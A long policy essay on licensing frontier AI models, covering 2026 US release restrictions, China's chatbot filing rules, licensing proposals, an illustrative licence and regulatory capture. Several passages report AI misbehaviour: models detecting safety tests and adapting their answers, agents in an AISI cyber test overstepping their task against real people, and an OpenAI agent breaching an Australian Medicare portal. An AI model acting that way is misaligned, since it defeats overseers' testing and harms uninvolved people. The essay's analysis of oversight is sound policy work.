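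OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had "shared" it with the government. Approval would have given officials, rather than OpenAI, the choice of who took part. OpenAI used the preview to test whether its safeguards stopped misuse without hindering legitimate work, much as a company might use an experimental radio licence. It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

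On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The limited stage had lasted about two weeks. Neither side published the terms of the request or what officials needed to see before clearing the model.

Control over partners may then have become more formal. On 17 July CNBC, citing unnamed people, reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would set up a central government body to decide which organisations get early access. Companies would need its approval before bringing a partner into a launch, according to Quartz (2026). The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

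### The unpublished August framework

The agencies' 60 days ended on 1 August. A White House official said the framework was complete by then and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that those three were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On 4 August officials showed the framework to invited companies, but they did not plan to publish it.

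The available details come from people who attended the briefings, mainly through Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a second article with that title. They said the framework covers closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, if the models are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk. The framework doesn't clearly define either term. During the review of up to 30 days, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part.

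They also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This is reasonable for testers, because results for an early version may not hold for the product, but it makes the delay more expensive for developers. If a frontier model earns most of its money within a year, a developer that holds back a finished one for 30 days loses about a twelfth of that time, unless it can use the month for other preparations.

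The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The order's disclaimer did not distinguish between open and closed models. The exemption spares smaller American developers a review they could not easily afford. It also reflects the fact that officials can't control access to a model after its developer has published the weights. But that arguably makes a review before publication more valuable for open models than for closed ones. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models.

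A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the voluntary American framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models.

Some smaller developers were dissatisfied despite being exempt. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that they worried customers would come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release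 details, and no official text appears to have come out by early December.

### Licensing without a statute

By Biber and Ruhl's definition, the 12 June letter comes close to creating a permit system for two models, because it prohibited an act unless an agency with discretion to refuse gave permission. It is unclear whether Congress gave Commerce this power and how far a court could review its use. GPT-5.6 was not subject to a permit system in this sense, because no law or order prohibited OpenAI from releasing it. The same is true of models under the August framework, as far as outsiders know its contents.

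Officials therefore have a legal basis for saying that they don't license models. They can also defend their actions on security grounds, because in June they faced a model with dangerous abilities, a report that its safeguards had failed and no procedure designed for the situation. In *Chenery*, the Supreme Court said agencies may decide without a rule when they could not foresee a problem or have too little experience with it, and both reasons fit the situation in June well. Kessler told Congress that he expected more rules on model releases, although he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

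However, Kessler also said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's path. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a developer that hears this from the head of export controls has a strong reason to treat a request as an instruction. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing in all but name. It accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and allow judicial review. The free-market R Street Institute objects to the restriction itself, arguing in *The Fable Fiasco* that all software has flaws that need patching and that a government shouldn't be able to shut down a model whenever somebody reports one.

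Some critics suspect retaliation against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. The timing of the Amazon report suggests another explanation, and OpenAI soon faced restrictions too, though milder ones. Without published criteria, Commerce can't easily prove that it would have treated another company the same way.

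Both companies accept some government involvement. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". After the settlement it asked for codified rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. OpenAI wanted "a repeatable process". Both have commercial reasons to prefer predictable rules, but their complaint about June seems fair. The government had a much better excuse for improvising in June than in the autumn, when it had a finished framework and chose to keep it private. Keeping the cyber tests themselves secret is easier to defend, because publishing them might help attackers or let developers train for them.

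### China's registration system

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other bodies. Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use.

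Formally, a company files its service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) rather than applying for a licence. Chinese ministries can't create administrative licences through their own rules, which may partly explain why the procedure is called a filing. But the CAC reviews the filing before a new chatbot opens to the public and can withhold acceptance, so officials have more control than the procedure's name suggests, as in the United States.

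The company first tests its own training data and model. It then sends its assessment to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), along with documents such as its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Local officials review the documents and try out the model before passing the case to the national office, which makes its own assessment. If the service passes, the CAC adds it to a public list.

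A technical document from February 2024, known as TC260-003, shows what the company has to prove. Its main numerical requirements are:

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
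| Questions the model should answer | A bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last requirement discourages developers from building models that pass by refusing everything. None of the reported American terms limited refusals, and Anthropic's new filter made refusals more common. A Chinese national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

The Chinese tests mainly cover content. The document lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", followed by others such as discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights. A chatbot could answer every political question as officials wish and still be dangerously good at breaking into computers. The American reviews concentrate on this hacking ability, for which it is much harder to set a pass mark.

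By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 services, 238 of them in that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has grown since. Local offices had also registered 105 applications that used a model the CAC had already accepted. China examines the underlying services individually, but these applications go through a lighter procedure, and their developers must show users which accepted model the product uses.

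The public list gives each service's name, provider and date of acceptance. It omits failures, the reasons for decisions and any changes that officials demanded. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what to change, and the process took months. Officials therefore have plenty of discretion even with published pass marks, because somebody still has to decide which answers are acceptable.

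If a provider finds illegal content after launch, it must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Officials can inspect the service, ask about its training data and algorithms, and suspend it if the provider refuses to correct a violation. These duties come from general rules, so a Chinese developer can read most of them before it builds anything, whereas Anthropic learned of its licence requirement three days after launch.

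## What a licence for a frontier AI model would contain

Several groups have proposed that frontier developers should need permission in advance, but they disagree about which activities should require it. The activities proposed include training a model, releasing it, running a large data centre and using AI for a particular job.

### What each proposal would license

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early proposal from a large group of researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It discusses requiring a licence to release a frontier model widely and possibly another to develop one. The release licence would work like drug approval. To get and keep it, the developer would have to meet safety standards, such as testing for dangerous abilities, letting outside experts examine the model and reassessing the risk if anyone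 discovers a new ability after release.

The case for a development licence is that much can go wrong before release. Thieves can steal an unfinished model, and companies often use new models internally long before the public can. A company may also keep a model to itself and sell only the model's output. A development licence could require the company to secure the model, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each training run. The United States already has similar rules in other fields. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous germs or toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

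Anderljung and colleagues thought that only the riskiest AI would justify a licence, and that licensing might be too burdensome for the models of 2023. Mythos comes much closer to the level of risk that they thought would justify one.

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, propose licensing a much wider group of systems, including those used in hiring, education and policing. Before selling a system, the provider would have to show that the system was secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The public could read this justification or a summary of it.

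Malgieri and Pasquale use two Italian cases to show the harm of acting late. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Many users had come to depend on these systems and were distressed to lose them, although Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act. To make licensing practical, they would start with the largest companies, for example those whose systems affect more than a million people. But a system that affects a million people has already been in use for some time, so its users may already depend on it by the time it needs a licence.

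The most detailed design is by Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, who adapts the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. It has five phases:

1. The developer tells the regulator how much computation it plans to use. Only models above 10²⁶ operations continue.
2. Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. It describes the model, the timetable, the safety measures and the security of its data centres, and predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training.
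3. During training, the developer tests intermediate versions. If the results fall outside the predicted range, it must revise its predictions, and the regulator can demand more security or pause the training. Meanwhile, the two sides agree on the requirements for release and the tests that will show whether the model meets them.
4. After training, the developer runs the tests and the regulator checks the results.
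5. After release, the developer must keep to the terms of the approval, and the regulator can order a recall.

The release requirements would combine general rules for all models with conditions for individual ones, as aircraft requirements do. One general rule for aircraft is that a plane's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The aviation regulator adds "special conditions" for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32. An AI regulator might learn, while a model is being trained, that it will be able to browse the internet by itself, and add a condition that the model obey websites' instructions to automated visitors.

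Salvador admits that AI has few tests as clear as the ten-minute test. The compute threshold is another weakness, because newer models can outperform much larger old ones. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters could outperform the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for a federal law. Its licence conditions, as quoted by Salvador, would require developers to maintain "risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance, and adverse incident reporting programs". Regulators could audit companies that applied for a licence. These conditions concern how a company runs itself, so holding a licence would not by itself show that a particular model was safe to release.

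In 2026, while Congress was still debating what to do, Anthropic gave it a draft bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the draft as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin objected that the draft seemed to make it very hard for the government to block a model. If he is right, it had little in common with licensing, in which the developer must justify releasing the model. Neither the Frontier Act nor the AI Kill Switch Act, another 2026 bill, appears to have become law by early December.

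The British campaign group ControlAI would go furthest. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences: one to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, one to run a data centre that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, and one to build applications on a licensed model. The regulator would automatically approve any application that did not make the model significantly more capable. A new board could order companies to shut models down.

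A data centre just below ControlAI's limit would need 10⁸ seconds (a little over three years) to train a model that required a training licence. That is a reasonable safety margin for one site, but a developer that linked ten such data centres could finish in about four months. The regulator would therefore have to look for groups of sites as well as large ones. ControlAI would also forbid AI systems to improve other AI systems, which would outlaw a common practice. Anthropic's Claude leads 26% of AI development tasks, according to a list by Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces.

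### An illustrative licence

None of these proposals includes the text of a licence for a particular model. The conditions below are illustrative, and all their numbers are invented. They are for a model that runs on its developer's servers, is unusually good at finding flaws in software and can carry out long tasks by itself as an agent.

| Subject | Condition | How the regulator checks | What would justify a change |
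|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted users | Up to 200 organisations may use the full version, once the developer has verified their identity and purpose. Everyone else gets a version with filters that block cyberattacks. | Compares customer records with access logs each month, and tries to open accounts under false names | Widen access after three months without serious misuse, or once freely available models can do the same things. Narrow it if customers misuse the model. |
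| Evaluations | Before release and every six months, an approved outside tester measures whether the model can attack networks, help make biological weapons or evade monitoring. The regulator gets the results within 14 days. | Repeats a random sample of the tests | Replace a test if the model gets nearly full marks or can recognise it |
| Weight security | The developer keeps the weights only in listed data centres. Two employees must approve every copy, and no connection may carry more than 5 gigabytes a day out of the building. | Inspects without warning, and hires experts once a year to try to steal the weights | Tighten if new abilities make the model more attractive to thieves |
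| Incident reports | The developer tells the regulator and anyone affected within 24 hours of learning that the model has broken into an outside system, that someone has stolen the weights or that a safeguard has failed. A full report follows within 30 days. | Searches a sample of logs for unreported incidents, and takes tips from employees and victims | Shorten the deadline after a late report. Narrow the definition if trivial reports hide serious ones. |
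| Retesting | The tester repeats the relevant evaluations before the developer adds a tool, weakens a safeguard or releases a version with at least 5% more training. | Checks that the model in use is the one the tester examined | Drop a trigger if that kind of change never affects the results. Add one if an unlisted change does. |
| Suspension | The regulator may suspend all or part of the licence for up to 14 days, with reasons, after a theft, a serious safeguard failure or false information. The developer must be able to switch off any listed function within an hour. | Orders shutdown drills without warning | Add a ground if new evidence reveals a danger that the list misses, after giving the developer 30 days to respond |

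The limit on outgoing data works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. If the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes, a thief with one connection would need 400 days to copy them. A thief with 100 connections would need only four days, so inspectors would also have to monitor total traffic across all connections.

To check which model is in use, an inspector can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of the model's weights change. The inspector has to do this on the servers that answer customers, since a dishonest developer could otherwise send the approved model's fingerprint while running another model. The retesting condition resembles the change control plans for medical devices, but lists only kinds of change.

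If Anthropic had run a shutdown drill before its June release, it would have discovered in time that it could not cut off foreign users separately.

Filters can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A regulator that sent a few forbidden requests through ordinary accounts every day might have found such a gap within a week.

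### How far outsiders can check a safety case

The condition on evaluations is the hardest to check, because test results mean little without an argument about what they prove, which developers call a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend). Two of them are that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that the company is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment.

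METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited and less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

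Outsiders can find serious weaknesses from documents alone. But a model that is safe because it isn't very capable may have a dangerous successor, so a regulator that relied on such a review could not extend the approval to the next model.

METR has since had much better access to Anthropic. On 15 October the company announced that six METR employees could use its internal tools almost as freely as its own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese newspaper *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*. In November METR published two documents based on extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already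 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had access to private data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A licence could give the regulator a right to see everything, with a separate rule about what it may publish, but it could not make the evidence any clearer.

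METR's earlier reviews show why the timing of a regulator's decision matters. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's (2026) review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 agreed that the risk was very low, but relied partly on evidence from the model's first weeks of public use, which nobody has before release. The 200 verified organisations in the illustrative licence would produce some evidence of this kind while few people were exposed.

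In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of auditing is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could verify or refute. She seems to be right about a condition such as "the developer must show that the model is aligned", which nobody could enforce at present. But conditions about who has access, where the weights are and what has changed since the last test do not depend on solving that problem.

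### When the model suspects a test

An evaluation is also less informative if the model knows it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models in Britain, reported in December that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

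A model might mention the possibility of a test every time and still behave exactly as it would with customers. But a tester who wants to check this has very few cases for comparison in which the model suspects nothing. In 1,000 tests, there would be only about 40. If the model does something forbidden in 2% of such cases, there is a 45% chance that none of those 40 would include a forbidden act.

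The regulator could therefore require the tester to report how often the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test, and could treat good behaviour as weak evidence if this happened often. Testers can make their tests more realistic, for example by removing inconsistencies in the data that give a test away. Records of real use would also help, because customers are not testing the model. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's figure, found that many of the properties that let people catch an agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than expected. As tests become less reliable, the case for limits on users and tools becomes stronger, because those limits reduce the harm a model can do even if it has fooled the tester.

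Tests can also be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the institute's response to an incident it reported in August. During a cyberattack test, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and was ready to resume most of its testing by 1 October. It had given the agents internet access because an attacker would have it, and it has since tightened that access. The tighter access makes the tests safer but may also make them less realistic and easier for a model to recognise as tests.

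The illustrative licence does not cover what happens if the only approved tester pauses its work. The regulator should approve at least two testers. If none of them can work, the developer could continue to serve its verified customers but not add new ones until testing resumes.

### The Medicare breach and the 24-hour deadline

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

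A 24-hour deadline starts only when the developer learns of the incident. It saves months if the company knows in June, but a company that does not check what its agent did until September can comply and still leave the victim waiting. The condition should therefore also require the developer to search its agents' logs within seven days of each task, and should start the 24 hours at the end of that period even if nobody has searched them. The victim would then hear within eight days of the task.

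Who receives the report matters as much as the deadline. If an American licence had required a report only to an American regulator, Australia would have depended on that regulator to pass it on, so the illustrative condition also requires the developer to tell anyone affected. Reports would help legislators too. Painter, METR's president, stressed in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (30 September 2026) that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done. Under this condition, a regulator would receive some of that information within days, without waiting for a hearing.

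### Licensing the model or its use

Critics of model licences point out that the same model can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, would therefore license each deployment, such as one system doing one job in one hospital. Each deployment would get five scores out of 100, for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of its records. It would need to reach a minimum on all five, so a high score for records could not make up for a failing score for human control. The result could be approval, approval with conditions or refusal. Certificates would expire and could be revoked.

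The minimum score and the conditions that a computer can check automatically are good ideas. But the scheme needs a score for alignment, and Cotra says nobody can yet measure alignment reliably. The formula is also confusing because it requires high scores for both risk and control, which makes sense only if a high risk score means low risk. The number of deployments could be enormous, so most would need a general permit.

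Regulators can set conditions for both the developer and the organisations that use its model. The developer is the only company that can protect the weights, test the unfiltered model and shut down a function for every customer, so its licence should require all three. A hospital knows how its doctors use the system and what happens to patients when the system fails, so a health regulator should hold the hospital to conditions on that use.

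### Weights that anyone can download

The illustrative conditions on users, weight security and shutdown would be useless for a model with published weights. A licence for such a model has to require the developer to meet nearly all its conditions before publication and to provide stronger evidence.

A harder problem is that a licensed model soon has unlicensed rivals. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A licence that restricts one developer's model may therefore delay wide access to its abilities by only about half a year.

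That delay is still useful if the 200 verified organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers have anything comparable. Once open models have caught up, the restriction mostly burdens honest customers, so the regulator should have to review it on a fixed date. Restrictions on help with biological weapons should perhaps last longer, because people cannot repair their bodies the way they repair software.

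### Expertise and money

A regulator that understands less than the companies it licenses may write bad conditions or accept whatever the companies propose. Anderljung and colleagues warn of this and suggest hiring specialists, using independent experts and making officials wait before they join a company they have regulated. Malgieri and Pasquale would use licence fees to pay for staff.

With so few developers, the cost would be modest. If a regulator employed 150 specialists at a full cost of $500,000 each, it would spend $75 million a year, or $15 million for each of five developers. For comparison, Anthropic has deals for $500 billion of computing, according to Calvin's list. Small developers might need a subsidy.

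AISI shows that a government can build a team able to test the most advanced models, and ControlAI wants to make it the British regulator. AISI's pause in testing shows the risk of relying on one team. A larger budget would do little about the lack of settled methods, which is also a problem for companies' researchers. A regulator should be able to hire people fairly quickly to check access logs and security, but it may take years before anybody can judge a safety case with confidence.

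### Moving abroad

A developer that dislikes a country's licences might train its models somewhere else. Salvador, writing about the United States, insists that regulation must not slow the country so much that it and its allies lose their lead. The seriousness of this objection depends on which activity needs the licence.

A release licence can apply to anyone who serves customers in the country, wherever the model was trained, just as a foreign drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell in the United States. A developer could avoid the requirement only by giving up the market, and it would lose more by giving up the United States or the EU than a country with few customers.

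A training licence is easier to avoid than a release licence. ControlAI's would apply to training runs of 10²⁵ operations or more, but a company could train its models outside Britain. Existing data centres cannot move, but a company may choose to build new ones in a country without the requirement. If several countries adopted similar training licences, developers would have fewer places to go, although each country that stayed out would attract more of them. A country acting alone would do better to start with release licences and add security conditions for any model weights stored on its territory.

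## Bargaining over conditions: capture and official leverage

Few regulators would write conditions like those in the illustrative licence without talking to the developer, which knows best what its systems can do and what each condition would cost. Bargaining can improve a condition, and it might have prevented the worldwide shutdown that followed Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic. But a company may also persuade the regulator to accept terms that benefit it at the public's expense. Officials, in turn, may exploit the company's need for permission by demanding something unrelated to the licence's purpose.

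### When influence counts as capture

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. Each firm can gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each customer loses too little to organise against it. Stigler considered control over who may enter a business one of the most valuable things an industry could get from government, and occupational licensing was one of his examples.

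This theory is easy to apply too freely, because a regulator that does what a company wants may simply have heard a good argument. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore set a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should describe what the public interest requires, clearly enough for others to dispute it, and show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

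Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. In the loss model above, a somewhat biased regulator can still do better than a slow general rule, so evidence of some influence may be a reason to repair a licensing scheme rather than abolish it.

### Relying on the company's information: the Boeing 737 MAX

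Dickinson thinks AI is especially prone to capture because it changes fast, companies know more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise how little they know seek advice from experts, many of whom work for those companies.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees do much of its checking, partly because it has too few engineers to do it all. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor, and later made the software much more powerful. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new plane without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training.

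In 2016 a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials responsible for training agreed, without knowing how powerful the software had become. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. In its 2020 report on the plane's certification, the House transportation committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did checks for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure.

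The 737 MAX case meets much of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Pilots needed to know about the MCAS software, the FAA accepted less training than it might otherwise have required, and the Southwest contract gave Boeing a motive to keep training requirements low. However, Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and officials who believe a lie aren't necessarily captured. The FAA's reliance on Boeing did make the lie harder to detect. Congress was partly responsible for that reliance, since it had pressed the FAA to delegate more.

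Congress tightened the law in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do its checks, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA has also imposed a condition on Boeing alone, barring it from making more than 38 737 MAX planes a month after a panel blew out of one in flight in January 2024. The FAA kept that limit until October 2025, when it raised it. An inspector could check this condition by counting planes, and it gave Boeing a strong reason to fix its quality control.

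### Who chooses the tester

An AI regulator would have a similar problem if developers chose and paid the outsiders who test their models. A tester that hopes to be hired again has a reason not to report too many problems. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tried a remedy in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, selected at random, the researchers and the state regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution.

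The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each change helped. The remedy would also be harder to apply to AI, because there are few qualified testers and a pollution reading is easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a model is hiding its abilities. But the remedy would cost developers little more than they already pay for testing, because they could pay the same money into a fund and the regulator could choose the tester.

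### Careers and familiarity

Regulators and companies compete for the same specialists, and an official who hopes to work for a company may treat it leniently. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. This evidence is unusually relevant to licensing because patent examiners, like licensing officials, decide applications one at a time.

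Ambition can also make officials stricter. In a 2015 study, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms that defend companies had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show their skill. They may have had less reason to be lenient because they were not hoping to work for the companies they pursued. In frontier AI, a handful of developers employ many of the specialists, so officials would often be judging a possible future employer.

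The waiting period that Anderljung and colleagues propose for departing officials would reduce this conflict of interest, but a long one would deter good applicants because technical knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. The regulator could apply the waiting period only to jobs at companies whose licences the official worked on, or pay former officials while they wait.

Working closely with a company for years can affect even officials who want nothing from it. The review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, in 2021 against the advice of an independent committee. A congressional inquiry found that the agency and the manufacturer had collaborated inappropriately. When the FDA approved Exondys 51 in 2016, the official who overruled her own reviewers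 had cited a concern that refusal could threaten the manufacturer's finances, which a drug regulator should not have to weigh against the evidence that a drug works.

Outside advisers are one safeguard. The review's most consistent finding is that the FDA usually follows its advisory committees, although this may only mean that both look at the same evidence. One study that tried to isolate the committees' influence found that a larger share of votes in favour made approval more likely and faster. But advisers can help only if the agency consults them, and the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021.

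### Fees and review deadlines

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of FDA reviews, and in return the agency has worked to target dates. Studies reviewed by Forrest and colleagues found that larger and more research-intensive firms got faster decisions in the early 1990s. After the fees began, reviews became 34% shorter on average, even allowing for the agency's extra resources, and the advantage of those firms shrank. These findings support a milder conclusion than the critics' worry that a regulator paid by an industry will serve it.

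Another study in the review attributes most of the gain in speed to staffing. It found that approval times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 extra staff, however those staff were funded. The fees don't seem to have bought favours for particular firms, but the industry as a whole might still have captured the agency if faster reviews let through too many unsafe drugs. The evidence is thin, because only 15 studies met the review's criteria, more than half came from two research programmes, and ten of the 15 mainly measured speed.

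Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared the safety of drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a review deadline with that of drugs it had approved at other times. For the drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds that the company later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high. The odds of a later black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind, were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

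The FDA said it could not replicate these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. An FDA official also pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. The comparison group was therefore small and possibly unusual.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis with data from a longer period and again linked last-minute approvals to more safety problems. They suggested that officials who were short of time neglected the last stage of a review, when they settle warnings and risk-management plans. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reported clear errors in the new data and missing variables. Once they corrected for these, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

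The dispute leaves the effect on safety uncertain. Even if Carpenter's team is right, the finding would be weak evidence of capture, since patients also wanted faster decisions and the team thinks drug companies themselves may have been hurt by the hurry. But the finding is a good reason to be careful with deadlines for AI. Under the American framework of August 2026, officials have up to 30 days to review a model whose developer is impatient to release it. A licensing law could let officials extend a deadline once, if they gave their reasons in writing, so that they would not have to choose between refusing a model and approving it before finishing their review.

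### Influence by AI companies

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence AI policy in the United States. Experts raised agenda-setting in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. They worried mainly that capture would produce weak AI regulation, or none, or would draw attention to some policy goals at the expense of others. The interviews can reveal how influence might work, but Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence that it changed a particular policy, which these interviews cannot provide.

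Many critics of licensing fear that large developers want strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, and critics accused him of trying to protect his company from competition. The following month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing would make the industry more concentrated and would fail anyway, because training a given model keeps getting cheaper.

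The concern about cost is sound. If an application costs $20 million whatever the size of the developer, it adds 1% to the cost of a $2 billion model but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. Biber and Ruhl cite a study from 2000 in which firms were larger on average in industries with heavier regulatory burdens. That is consistent with regulatory costs favouring large firms, although governments may also regulate some industries more heavily because their firms are large.

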